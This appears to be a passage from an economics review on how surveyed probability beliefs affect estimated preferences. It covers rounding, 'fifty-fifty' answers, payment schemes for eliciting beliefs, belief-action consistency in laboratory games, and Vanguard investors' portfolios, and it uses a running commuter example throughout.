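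Their data do show what could go wrong in such a version. Men who later worked in health had expected, as students, to earn about $123,000 a year more there than in education. Men who went into other careers had expected a premium of only about $52,000. A researcher who assumed that everyone expected what doctors actually earn would greatly overestimate how much money the second group thought they were turning down, and would therefore overestimate how much these men disliked the idea of medicine.

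The Duke researchers also tried to remove the effect of tastes. Each man had answered for every subject, so they could compare his chance of a business career if he took economics with his chance if he took, say, history, and relate that difference to the difference in the pay he expected. His general liking for business is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With this adjustment, doubling expected earnings multiplied the odds of a career by about 1.9 instead of 2.6, a much smaller drop than in the New York experiment.

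The two studies aren't directly comparable because one is about degrees and the other about careers, and students may find it easier to change a career plan than a half-finished degree. The Duke method also doesn't remove career preferences that depend on the subject studied. If a man thinks studying economics would increase both his pay in business and his interest in business, the estimated effect of pay still includes some of the effect of that interest.

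Even so, much besides money mattered to the men. In the 2016 survey, 112 of them gave new probabilities and expected earnings for each career. On average, they expected to earn about $30,000 a year (14%) less than if they were certain to enter their best-paid option. Arcidiacono and colleagues take this gap as a sign of how much other features of a job matter. They calculated it directly from the men's answers, without a model of choice.

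Stated plans added much less in Wilbert van der Klaauw's study of teachers. They made the estimates more precise but barely changed them. The respondents, Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1972, named a job but not the salary or chance of finding work they expected in it. Their answers therefore couldn't correct the model's assumptions about pay and job prospects the way smokers' answers corrected assumptions about risk, so the result doesn't show that beliefs about the world are unimportant.

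### When beliefs make a difference

Measured beliefs changed the estimated preferences most where people's beliefs were wrong in a consistent direction and the model included a preference that could explain the resulting choices instead. For smokers, that preference was patience, and for parents, it was how much they wanted a particular school. Where people were right on average, as with birth control, assuming that they all believed the same thing distorted the estimates.

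Large errors in people's beliefs don't always have large effects on their behaviour. The New York students were badly wrong about pay, but correcting their beliefs raised the average chance of graduating in economics or business only from 30.4% to 31.6%. The chance for engineering and computing rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, and the chance for the humanities fell from 42.6% to 38.7%. Pay had little influence on their choices, so a researcher who was wrong about their pay beliefs could still judge their plans fairly accurately, but might badly misestimate how much pay mattered to them.

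Sometimes people can't act on what they believe. Kosar and O'Dea describe a study by Delavande and colleagues (2020) of how college students divide their time among studying, volunteering, internships and other activities. What students expected to gain explained some of the variation, but their circumstances, such as family responsibilities and access to internships, explained more. A model that left out these circumstances might treat a student who has to work evenings as one who doesn't value studying.

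It is harder to tell whether the new estimates of preferences are right. De Bresser's model predicted the response to a reform better when it used people's own beliefs, but that prediction tested the beliefs, the preferences and the choice rule together, so it can't confirm the preferences separately. Wang's result shows that estimates of smokers' patience depend on what the smokers are assumed to know. To confirm the higher estimate, a researcher would need separate evidence of how patient those smokers are, perhaps from choices between money now and money later.

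In the New York experiment, "taste" is whatever remains after the model has accounted for earnings, ability, working hours and marriage. It is by far the largest influence on students' choices. If the two subjects did not differ, a student would be as likely to choose engineering as the humanities, so the odds would be 1. Adding students' expected earnings raises the average odds of choosing engineering over the humanities slightly, to 1.03. Adding everything else, mostly tastes, lowers them to 0.17. Wiswall and Zafar did not compare these tastes with students' own accounts of what they enjoyed. Zafar had asked such questions in an earlier study, but they note that a survey can hardly cover every reason for liking a subject.

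Delavande and Zafar (2019) came closer to an independent check in a study of how students in Pakistan choose between universities. They estimated preferences from the students' rankings of universities at their real cost, then used the model to predict their rankings if money were no obstacle. According to Kosar and O'Dea, the predictions were close to the rankings that students gave when asked to imagine that situation. This tests the model, but both sets of rankings came from a survey, and neither shows where the students would have enrolled.

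## When reported probabilities are accurate measures of belief

Using stated beliefs in a model makes sense only if people report the probabilities they actually believe, whether or not those probabilities are correct. For example, a commuter who thinks the chance of a traffic jam is 30% but says 50% has misreported their belief, even if the true chance is 50%.

Suppose this commuter takes the road on 73% of mornings, so their expected bridge time and their dislike of the bridge, measured in minutes, add up to 50. They believe there is a 30% chance of a jam, so they expect the bridge to take 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes for their dislike of the bridge. A researcher who uses the reported 50% gets an expected time of 50 minutes and concludes that the commuter doesn't mind the bridge.

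The hidden 12 minutes affect predictions. If the commuter learned that the bridge jams only one morning in ten, their log-odds of taking the road would be 0.1 × (26 + 12 − 40) = −0.2, so they would take it 45% of the time. Without the 12 minutes, the researcher would predict 20%. An assistant's advice would sometimes be wrong too. When the bridge is clear, the commuter is better off taking it despite the dislike. But when the crossing takes 30 minutes, they would rather take the 40-minute road, and an assistant that relied on their answer would send them over the bridge.

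Nobody can look up what a person believes, so researchers mostly have to test reports indirectly.

### Fifty percent and "fifty-fifty"

Surveys that ask people how likely an unlikely event is, such as dying of breast cancer, sometimes get surprisingly many answers of exactly 50%. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reported two studies that traced the extra 50s to questions that let people give any number. The extra 50s disappeared when people chose from a scale with the options written out. Some people apparently say 50 because they use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) treated the extra 50s as errors and looked for ways to redistribute them among other numbers.

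If the commuter's 50 means "no idea", the researcher still can't infer the commuter's preference. The belief could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the commuter might dislike the bridge by 30 minutes or like it by 30 minutes.

*What can we learn from the fifties?* re-examined what Americans told the Survey of Economic Expectations about stock returns in 1999–2001, and found that at least 65% of the answers of 50 carried no information. Discarding every 50 would be a crude remedy, because up to 35% of them may have been informative, and at least 30% of the answers identified as uninformative were some other number.

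### Rounded answers and vague beliefs

In the middle of the scale, people mostly answer in multiples of five, but near the ends they give answers such as 1, 2, 98 or 99. An answer of 3 therefore probably means 3, while an answer of 30 might stand for anything from 25 to 35. Some people may say 0 for any small chance and 100 for any large one.

A person's answers to a whole set of questions might show how coarsely they round, which a single answer can't. Manski describes how he and Francesca Molinari (2010) looked at every percent-chance answer each person gave in the 2006 Health and Retirement Study (HRS). About 12% of respondents gave at least one answer that wasn't a multiple of five. About 51% went no finer than multiples of five, and about 26% no finer than multiples of ten. A small group used only 0, 50 and 100. Manski and Molinari proposed using each person's rounding pattern to turn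 that person's answers into ranges.

Applied to a commuter who says 50 and takes the road 73% of the time, the idea works roughly like this:

| Finest numbers the commuter uses elsewhere | Beliefs that 50 could stand for | Dislike of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of five | 47.5% to 52.5% | −1.5 to 1.5 minutes |
| Multiples of ten | 45% to 55% | −3 to 3 minutes |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 25% to 75% | −15 to 15 minutes |

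For most people, rounding makes the answer less precise by a few minutes. For the third commuter, it removes nearly all the information the researcher wanted from the answer. The method also relies on each person rounding in much the same way across questions, so it can give wrong results for people who are exact about their health and vague about the stock market.

People may round for convenience or because they have no exact number in mind. To find out which, Manski and Molinari asked 552 members of another US panel for their chance of living to 75, then asked whether the answer was exact. Of these, 288 said they had been rounding or approximating. When asked what they had in mind, 248 gave a range, averaging 17.6 percentage points wide. So about 45% of the whole group held what economists call an imprecise probability. If the commuter's belief about the bridge were that vague, the estimate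 of the dislike would be uncertain by about 11 minutes, even if the commuter answered honestly.

In a 2022 study with Pamela Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked HRS respondents similar questions about dementia and long-term care. Nearly half had a range of probabilities in mind. Many fewer did when they were asked about care while supposing that they had dementia, or that they didn't. Much of the vagueness about care therefore came from vagueness about dementia, which suggests that researchers can get more precise answers by asking about one uncertain thing at a time.

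Surveys could let everyone answer with a range. *Capturing richer information* points out that a range also separates people who are unsure from people who mean the midpoint. A commuter who has no idea whether there will be a jam can say "0 to 100", and one who thinks a jam is as likely as not can say "50". But the formula for expected utility needs a single probability, so a researcher with a range must also assume either that the commuter acts on its middle or that the commuter is cautious and acts on its worst end.

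### Answers too close to the middle

People who are unsure of their answers also tend to put them too near 50%. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied this in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, participants knew how likely each of two urns was to have been chosen and what mix of coloured balls each contained. After seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn, they estimated how likely it was to be each urn, which can be calculated exactly using the rules of probability. They then said how certain they were that the correct answer was very close to their own. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, and participants reported some for more than 90% of their answers.

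Their estimates imply these average answers:

| Correct probability | Average answer with no doubt | Average answer with 50% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 31% |
| 90% | 83% | 70% |

Harder versions of the task, such as ones that displayed the numbers as algebra, made people more doubtful and moved their answers closer to the middle. In stock market forecasts, people with more doubt also gave answers that followed the historical record less closely.

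Suppose something similar happens to the two groups of commuters who believed that the chance of a jam was 10% and 50%, and took the road on 27% and 80% of mornings. With accurate reports, the researcher found a sensitivity of 0.1 per minute and a dislike of 4 minutes. Now suppose that every report moves halfway towards 50%, so the first group says 30%. The difference in reported bridge times shrinks from 24 minutes to 12, and the equations become

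k × (38 + d − 40) = −1

k × (50 + d − 40) = 1.4

These give a sensitivity of 0.2 and a dislike of −3. The researcher would conclude that commuters cared twice as much about time as they do and slightly liked the bridge. Random reporting errors instead make people look less sensitive to what they expect. A researcher who knows only that the reports are poor can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

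Stretching the reports back out may be a mistake. Enke and Graeber also asked people to value gambles with stated odds, so participants didn't have to form a belief about the odds. People with more doubt responded less to the odds there too. This suggests that the pull towards the middle comes partly from how people use probabilities, and not only from how they report them. If a commuter who says 30% also chooses a route as though the chance were 30%, the model should use 30%, even if careful thought would have led them to 10%.

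### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

The binarized rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize, was meant to make honest reporting the best choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it does so in practice, using a case where they already knew the right report. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for example eight in ten, and then asked for that chance, so an accurate report would repeat the number.

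Every participant heard that honest answers gave the best chance of winning $8. One group of about 60 also saw exactly how each possible answer would affect their chances, while another group of 60 did not. A third group saw these figures and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. The table shows the percentage of wrong reports in each group.

| What participants saw | All questions | True chance of 50% | Other true chances |
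|---|---|---|---|
| Full details of the payment | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

With full details, the wrong answers were off by 17 points on average. When the true chance was not 50%, they were more often too close to 50% than too close to 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer the true chance.

The payments explain why participants' reports are pulled towards 50%. A participant who knows there is an 80% chance that the urn is red, and reports 80%, has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. That looks like a good trade to someone who doesn't weigh it by how likely each colour is, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whatever the colour, and some participants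 said they chose it for that reason. With the calculator, reports were no longer pulled towards 50%, but many were still wrong.

Danz and colleagues then repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. In the original, men were more overconfident about how well they had done, which explained part of the gap in entry. The repeat found the same when participants didn't see the payment details. When participants did see them, the difference in reported confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped to explain who competed. An economist with only the second set of data might have attributed the gap in entry to taste for competition, when part of it came from beliefs.

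Later tests have not strengthened the case for the binarized rule. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared it with simply asking people what they believe and with a method that has them choose between a bet and a lottery ticket. Both the binarized rule and the bet-or-ticket method produced larger errors than simply asking, and took participants more time and effort. The binarized rule's errors were the largest. Niklas Lehmann (2025) planned a replication of the Pittsburgh experiment using the odds of the UK National Lottery, but recruited eight participants instead of the 140 he wanted, too few to support a conclusion either way.

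Payment can still change answers a great deal outside the laboratory. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024), rewarding people for accurate inflation forecasts reduced the forecasts' upward bias by 3.4 percentage points and disagreement between people by a third. People who were rewarded also tried harder. This is useful to a central bank that wants good forecasts, but it may be a problem for someone inferring preferences, because a person who thinks hard for a reward can end up with a different belief from the one behind their everyday choices. For example, a commuter paid to predict traffic jams might check the traffic records for the first time in years and give a more accurate answer that is further from what they believed when they chose their road.

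In an experiment, the safest approach seems to be to promise a reward for honest answers without showing how it is calculated, which worked best in Pittsburgh. Participants there could ask for the details at the end, and one out of 60 did. The results give little reason to add a complicated payment to a survey question that people can answer without one.

### Deaths, repeated questions and news

To show that reported probabilities reflect real beliefs, researchers have looked for evidence that would be hard to explain if people were making the numbers up.

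The question about living to 75 is one of the longest tested. Manski, citing work by Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry, notes that older Americans' answers in the HRS are reasonably accurate compared with life tables. In 2002, Hurd and McGarry checked the answers against who had since died. Survivors had, on average, given themselves chances about 50% higher than those who died. People also lowered their answers after developing a serious illness or losing a parent.

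Random answers could not have predicted deaths, so the reports reflected something respondents knew about their own health and families. But predicting deaths tests whether the reports rank people correctly more than whether the probabilities are the right size. If everyone reported a probability ten percentage points above their belief, the reports would predict deaths just as well, yet a model that used them would underestimate people's patience.

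Teenagers did much worse in a large US survey that began in 1997, greatly overstating their chance of dying within the next year or the next few years. Adults in the Survey of Economic Expectations also overstated their risk of burglary. Men gave an average chance of 16% for the coming year and women 17%, although only 5% of the men and 3% of the women had been burgled in the year before.

Manski considers whether people who overestimate their risk of burglary mix up how likely it is with how bad it would be. If they do, the reported number is partly a preference, and asking people for their beliefs won't separate the two. But the same adults weren't too pessimistic about losing their jobs or their health insurance, which are also bad. Another possible cause is that some people answer 50% when they have no idea. If 30% of people did this and everyone else said 2%, the average would be 0.3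 × 50 + 0.7 × 2 = 16.4%. For this explanation to work, people would have to be more unsure about burglary than about their own jobs, which seems plausible, though nobody has shown it.

Asking people again is a simpler check. Dominitz and Manski studied 3,885 Americans who twice estimated, six months apart, the chance that a stock fund would rise over the following year. About 18% gave exactly the same answer, and 42.5% gave answers within ten points of each other. Of those who first said less than 50%, only 22% later said more than 50%. In the commuter example, ten points is equivalent to six minutes of dislike, so this is fairly loose agreement. Some of the change was probably sensible, since the market rose during the study. Well over a third of the identical answers came from the 7% of the sample who said 50% both times, and someone who had no idea in either interview could give that answer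 twice.

The same survey contains a better sign that people understood the question. It also asked for the chance that the fund would rise by more than inflation, which is less likely than rising at all when inflation is positive. On average, people gave this a probability about ten points lower.

People also revise their reported beliefs in response to news. Nearly all of a group of US professional forecasters lowered their individual median forecasts of 2001 economic growth between the third and fourth quarters of that year, after the September 11 attacks. Ordinary people do this too, as the New York students did when they saw what graduates earn. A change in the right direction doesn't establish that the starting number was accurate, but in an information experiment the researcher uses the change. If a student's answers are always 5,000 dollars too high, subtracting the first answer from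 the second removes the error.

### Testing beliefs about income

Income is a natural subject for testing rational expectations because surveys record both what people expect to earn and what they later earn. The obvious test, comparing the two averages, can miss many departures from rational expectations.

Suppose everyone in a town will earn either $45,000 or $55,000, with even odds and no way to know which. With rational expectations, they would all expect $50,000. If half expected $40,000 and half expected $60,000, the average expectation would still be $50,000, so the simple test of comparing average expectations with average earnings would not reveal the error. But nobody in the town earns $60,000, so the optimists must be mistaken. Luck makes actual earnings more spread out than accurate expectations, so a researcher who finds that expectations are more spread out than earnings can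 reject rational expectations, even without knowing which worker earned what.

D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020), in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to the New York Fed's survey. Household heads' expectations were about right on average, so the simple test did not reject rational expectations, but the new test strongly rejected them. The rejection was clear among people without a college degree. Among graduates, the test could not reject the assumption, which makes it more believable for them but doesn't prove it.

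How economists should use the belief data depends on why the test failed. People without degrees may hold mistaken beliefs and report them accurately, in which case they are the people economists should ask. But if their beliefs are reasonable and they report them badly, using their answers could be worse than assuming their beliefs were right. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show that random error in the answers won't make the test fail as long as it is no larger than the unpredictable variation in people's earnings plus any error in the earnings data. Ordinary carelessness in answering is therefore unlikely to explain the failure on its own, but larger reporting errors might.

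The test is less informative for a yes-or-no event such as a traffic jam, because it only compares the average reported chance with how often the event happens. If a bridge jams one morning in ten, commuters could pass even if half of them say the chance of a jam is 0% and half say 20%.

### Which answers to trust

People report more accurate probabilities when they have experience with the subject. This is consistent with older people forecasting their own survival more accurately than the public forecasts the stock market, and with people forecasting job loss more accurately than burglary. But people can lack relevant experience even when the question is about their own lives. Teenagers were asked about their own chances of dying, and few of them had any reason to know how rarely people their age die.

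People may also report their beliefs more accurately when asked about the near future, but the evidence for this is indirect. Manski cites experiments by Paul Ruud, Daniel Schunk and Joachim Winter in which people rounded more as they became more uncertain, and most people are less certain about ten years from now than about tomorrow. However, the older respondents were often looking many years ahead, and the teenagers a few years at most. Nearness probably helps when people also know more about the event, like a commuter who has crossed the bridge a hundred times and is asked about tomorrow morning.

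The evidence on wording is firmer, because researchers can change a question and see whether the answers change. A written scale removed the surplus 50s, and fixing the dementia diagnosis narrowed people's ranges. *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy* compares asking Dutch adults what age they would live to with asking their chances of reaching various ages and finding the age at which the chance fell to 50%. The second method gave lifespans about 3.5 years longer. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since deaths in middle age pull the average lifespan below the median and people asked for "an age" could have given either. A researcher who took one answer for the other would still misjudge how long these people were planning for.

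Finally, the quality of reported probabilities depends on who is answering. The two Dutch measures agreed more closely for younger people and for those of higher socioeconomic status, perhaps because these groups were more comfortable with probabilities. In the Michigan survey, 13% of people with no education beyond high school didn't answer the question about the stock fund, compared with 3% of those with a bachelor's degree. In the 2026 comparison, skill with probabilities reduced errors under the bet-or-ticket method but not under the binarized rule.

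Researchers often drop weak answers. The Dutch study excluded people whose answers contradicted each other, and those people were more likely than the rest to be men and to have low incomes. Preferences estimated from the remaining answers describe the people who are best at percentages, so a policy or an AI system based on those preferences would fit everyone else less well.

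## Whether people act on the beliefs they report

A person can report a belief accurately and then choose without using it. Suppose a commuter honestly puts the chance of a jam on the bridge at 50%, but picks a route each morning as though it were 10%, because recent trips have been clear. A researcher who uses the 50% figure to infer preferences from these choices will underestimate how much the commuter dislikes the bridge.

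Laboratory games can test fairly directly whether people act on the beliefs they report. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so if players only want as much money as possible, each belief about the opponent implies a best choice, called the best response. The experimenter can count how often players choose the best response to the belief they reported.

### Simple games and harder ones

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play one game 60 times against the same opponent. Both players picked green or red. One of them earned these points, worth five cents each, and the opponent got the rest of a total of eight:

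| | Opponent plays green | Opponent plays red |
|---|---|---|
| Play green | 6 | 3 |
| Play red | 3 | 5 |

If p is the chance that the opponent plays green, green is worth 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p on average, and red is worth 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p, so green is the better choice when p is above 40%. Before each choice, players wrote down their probabilities for the opponent's choice and could earn up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule.

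About 75% of choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with the 50% that random play would produce. Economists had previously inferred players' beliefs from past moves, assuming either that players expect the opponent to repeat the last move or that they go by the average of all the opponent's moves so far. Each assumption fitted only about 55% of choices.

Using stated beliefs also nearly doubled the estimate of how much players cared about money. In a logit model, the estimated sensitivity to expected payoffs was 0.57 with stated beliefs and 0.30 with beliefs based on the average of past moves.

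Yet the stated beliefs weren't especially accurate. Players earned an average of $4.26 for their predictions, and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the average of past moves. This isn't a problem for inferring preferences, because the researcher wants the belief behind the choice, whether or not it was correct.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) got a much less encouraging result in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*. Their participants played 14 different games once each, with three options per player, and stated beliefs about what their opponents would do. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Their beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. According to the working-paper version, people seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

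Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, collected rates from seven such studies and added experiments of their own. The raw rates are hard to compare because a random choice fits the stated belief half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. The last column below roughly adjusts for this by assuming that some choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random. For Nyarko and Schotter, if half the choices followed the belief and half were random, the rate would be 50% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

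| Study | Options per player | Choices that fit the stated belief | Choices that follow it, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri (2013) | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 57% |
| Rey-Biel (2009), games with a fixed total payoff | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |

The number of options doesn't fully explain the difference. Practice may matter, since Nyarko and Schotter's players played one game 60 times, while Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's played 14 games once each. The order of the tasks may matter too. In the 14-game study, people acted on their stated beliefs 59% of the time when they stated them before choosing.

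These rates also give small and large mistakes equal weight. In the green and red game, someone who puts the chance of green at 41% and plays red loses only a twentieth of a point on average. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for such mistakes in a joint statistical model of choices and reports, and still rejected the hypothesis that the choices and reports came from the same beliefs.

Wolff and Folli suggest that people may not have one fixed belief to report. Someone betting on a football match might think their team has a 60% chance of winning, then remember an injured striker and think 33%, without learning anything new. In Wolff and Folli's model, a person draws a new probability from a range of plausible ones each time they need a belief. The probability they act on can therefore differ from the one they report, especially when the range is wide.

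In the main experiment, 55 participants saw up to 360 earlier choices, then tried to pick a different box from the one an earlier participant had picked. On average, seeing more information didn't make their choices match the beliefs they reported any better. In the model, this happens because information can make people less sure when it contradicts what they first thought. In a second experiment, participants stated their beliefs again after seven seconds with no new information, and often gave different answers. A third experiment gave further evidence that people who are less certain of their beliefs are less likely to act on the ones they report.

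### When asking changes the choice

Asking people about their beliefs may also change their choices. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested this with a lopsided game in which one player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. The first player received $3.80 for up and left, and 20 cents for down and right. Otherwise, the second player received 20 cents.

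Pairs of students played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, nobody answered questions about beliefs. In 46 pairs, players guessed their partner's next move for no reward. In another 46, they reported a probability each round and earned money for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule.

The scoring rule changed how the first player behaved, while the simple guess made no significant difference. Rutström and Wilcox also estimated first players' initial beliefs from how they played. Those who answered no questions played as though their partner had an 89% chance of choosing left. Those under the scoring rule played as though the chance was 45%, much closer to the 35% of their partners who actually did. Their estimated sensitivity to expected payoffs was also more than 50% higher.

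Rutström and Wilcox think the $3.80 prize attracts people to "up" almost automatically, and having to report a probability makes them consider whether their partner's move will let them win it. The second player had no such prize, and the questions didn't noticeably change that player's choices. Nyarko and Schotter's game had no such prize either. When they repeated it with 26 people and no belief questions, the average of past moves fitted 59% of choices, a small difference from the 55% it fitted when they asked the questions.

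A researcher who estimates preferences from people under the scoring rule would therefore overestimate how much other people respond to payoffs. In this experiment, beliefs inferred from past play also predicted first players' choices better than stated beliefs did, at least in a model where players could take account of what both sides had just done.

Researchers can check for this effect by not asking a random group the questions, or avoid it by asking after the choice. But people asked afterwards may state a belief that justifies what they did. A commuter who took the road because they hate the bridge might say a jam on the bridge seemed likely, and a researcher who believed this would not learn that they dislike the bridge. Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge that even when the question comes before the choice, players might decide on a move first and then find a belief to match.

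### Investors and their forecasts

Outside the laboratory, investors give researchers a chance to compare beliefs with expensive decisions. The textbook benchmark comes from a 1969 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which an investor can adjust their portfolio at no cost:

share in stocks = (expected stock return − safe return) / (γ × variance of stock returns)

Here γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 4 and returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, the variance is 0.04. One extra percentage point of expected return then adds 1 / (4 × 0.04) = 6.25 percentage points to the share in stocks.

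*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) compared this benchmark with what clients of the investment company Vanguard believed and owned. The survey ran every two months and produced 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard. Respondents who expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks, roughly a tenth of the benchmark.

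Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares*, found an even weaker link among about 4,400 Vanguard clients aged 55 or over. They also measured risk tolerance, by asking people to choose between a guaranteed level of spending and a gamble that might double or reduce it. Expected return, perceived risk and risk tolerance all affected the share of their portfolios that people held in stocks in the direction the theory predicts, and the relative sizes of the effects were about right. Correcting for survey errors doubled the effects, but they were still only about 5% as large as the theory predicts.

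A researcher who trusted both the reports and the benchmark would have to attribute the 0.7 to extreme caution. With the same variance, a figure of 0.7 implies a γ of 1 / (0.7 × 0.04), or about 36. Someone that cautious who expected stocks to beat safe assets by 5 points a year would put only 3.5% of their money in stocks. Stockholders in the survey by Ameriks and colleagues held 56% on average, which would imply a γ of about 2. No single level of risk aversion fits both how much stock people own and how little their holdings vary with their forecasts, so something else must be wrong.

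### How errors in reports flatten the slope

Noisy reports are one possible cause, and their effect on a linear regression is easy to calculate. Suppose

choice = a + b × belief + other influences

report = belief + error

and that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the beliefs or the other influences. A regression of choices on reports estimates the slope as the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the reports. The errors add nothing to the covariance, which is b × variance of beliefs. But they do add to the variance of the reports, so

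estimated slope = b × variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of errors)

The fraction that multiplies the true slope, b, is the attenuation factor. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and measurement errors have one of 15, the factor is 400 / (400 + 225) = 0.64. The estimated slope is then 64% of the true one, and a larger sample won't correct this bias.

Suppose a group of commuters has a sensitivity of 0.1 per minute. On average, they expect the bridge to take 38 minutes and dislike it as much as another 12 minutes of travel. Their average log-odds of taking the road are 0.1 × (38 + 12 − 40) = 1. A researcher who regresses their log-odds on their noisy reports gets a sensitivity of 0.064. To match that average, the researcher has to estimate the dislike at 17.6 minutes, because 0.064 × (38 + 17.6 − 40) = 1. The researcher therefore underestimates how much the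 commuters care about time and overestimates their dislike of the bridge, measured in minutes. If they all learned that the chance of a jam was 10%, a commuter with these average preferences would take the road 45% of the time, but the researcher would predict 56%.

Asking the same people twice can correct this attenuation. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated, the answers vary together only because of the underlying beliefs. Their covariance is then 400 and their correlation is 400 / 625 = 0.64, the same as the attenuation factor. Dividing the estimated slope by this correlation gives the true slope. Averaging the two answers helps less because it only halves the error variance, which raises the factor to 400 / 512.5 = 0.78.

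The correction is too small if people make the same error twice, for example by saying "fifty-fifty" each time when they have no idea. Suppose 125 of the 225 units of error variance come from repeated errors. The correlation between the two answers rises to 525 / 625 = 0.84, and the corrected slope is 0.64 / 0.84, or 76% of the true one. If beliefs change between the two questions, the correlation is too low and the correction is too large. For a logit model, where the relationship isn't a straight line, researchers can model the reports and choices together, as Bellemare and colleagues did for the ultimatum game.

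Noise alone can't plausibly explain the Vanguard results. To shrink a slope of 6.25 to 0.7, the errors would need about eight times the variance of the beliefs, and two answers from the same investor would have a correlation of only about 0.11. But Giglio and colleagues found that lasting differences between people accounted for 40–60% of the variation in reported beliefs. If those differences reflect what people believe, rather than habits of answering too high or too low, the largest correction for noise divides the slope by 0.4. That gives 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, still far below the benchmark of 6.25.

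### Inertia, doubt and the wrong model

Many investors rarely look at their portfolios. Suppose everyone starts with the same share in stocks and then changes their forecast, but only one person in ten trades. If those who trade follow the benchmark exactly, the average share in stocks changes by 0.1 × 6.25, or about 0.6 points, for each point of change in expected return. These investors could all have a γ of 4, but a researcher who treated their portfolios as up-to-date choices would conclude that they were about ten times as cautious as they are.

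The Vanguard data partly fit this account. Changes in investors' beliefs did little to predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, those changes helped predict whether they would buy or sell stocks, and how much. Portfolios also followed beliefs more closely among people who traded often, paid attention to their investments or held accounts with tax advantages.

But inertia should matter less when people disagree for years, as these investors did, because even someone who trades only once every few years has time to act on a lasting belief. Inertia therefore explains a slow response to news better than it explains why people who stay optimistic or pessimistic for years hold such similar portfolios.

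Investors' doubt about their own forecasts could explain that. Suppose an investor reports an expected return of 10% but has little confidence in it, and so gives it a quarter of the weight and a conventional figure of 6% the rest. They act as though they expect 7%. If everyone did this, the slope would fall to a quarter of the benchmark, and an investor with a γ of 4 would appear to have a γ of 16. Asking twice wouldn't reveal the doubt, because the investor could honestly say 10% both times. The researcher would need to know how much the investor relies on the forecast. Enke and Graeber's experiments on cognitive uncertainty suggest that such doubt can affect choices as well as reports. Giglio and colleagues found that confident investors' portfolios followed their beliefs more closely.

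They estimated that a confident, attentive investor who traded often and held a tax-advantaged account would respond about three times as strongly as average. They describe this as close to the benchmark, but it means the investor's stock share would rise by only about 2 percentage points for each additional percentage point of expected return. That is about a third of the 6.25 in the calculation above and would still imply a γ of about 12.

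Some of the remaining gap may come from the benchmark, which assumes that investors care only about the average return and its variance. Giglio and colleagues found that the perceived chance of a crash was a better measure of risk than the perceived variance, but this makes the puzzle slightly worse, because people who expected high returns also tended to think a crash was less likely. Both beliefs should lead them to hold more stock, so leaving out crash risk would normally make the estimated slope too steep. Ameriks and colleagues allowed for housing and future earnings, with little effect on their results.

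Or investors may not be weighing risk against return at all. Someone who keeps 60% in stocks because an adviser recommended it will hold the same share whatever returns they forecast. Their portfolio is therefore weak evidence of how much they dislike risk. A program that estimated their risk aversion, γ, from it and managed their money accordingly could give them a portfolio they wouldn't want.

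### Noise in choices and valuations

Choices can be noisy too. In the linear regression above, random noise in choices doesn't bias the slope, but it can make two measures of the same preference disagree. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people make up their preferences as they answer instead of having stable ones.

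O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, showed that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose half of a group prefer the safer bet. They choose it 90% of the time, but price it higher only 60% of the time. The other half prefer the riskier bet, but still choose the safer one 40% of the time and price it higher 10% of the time. Each person favours the bet they prefer more often than not in both tasks, but across the group, the safer bet is chosen 65% of the time and priced higher only 35% of the time.

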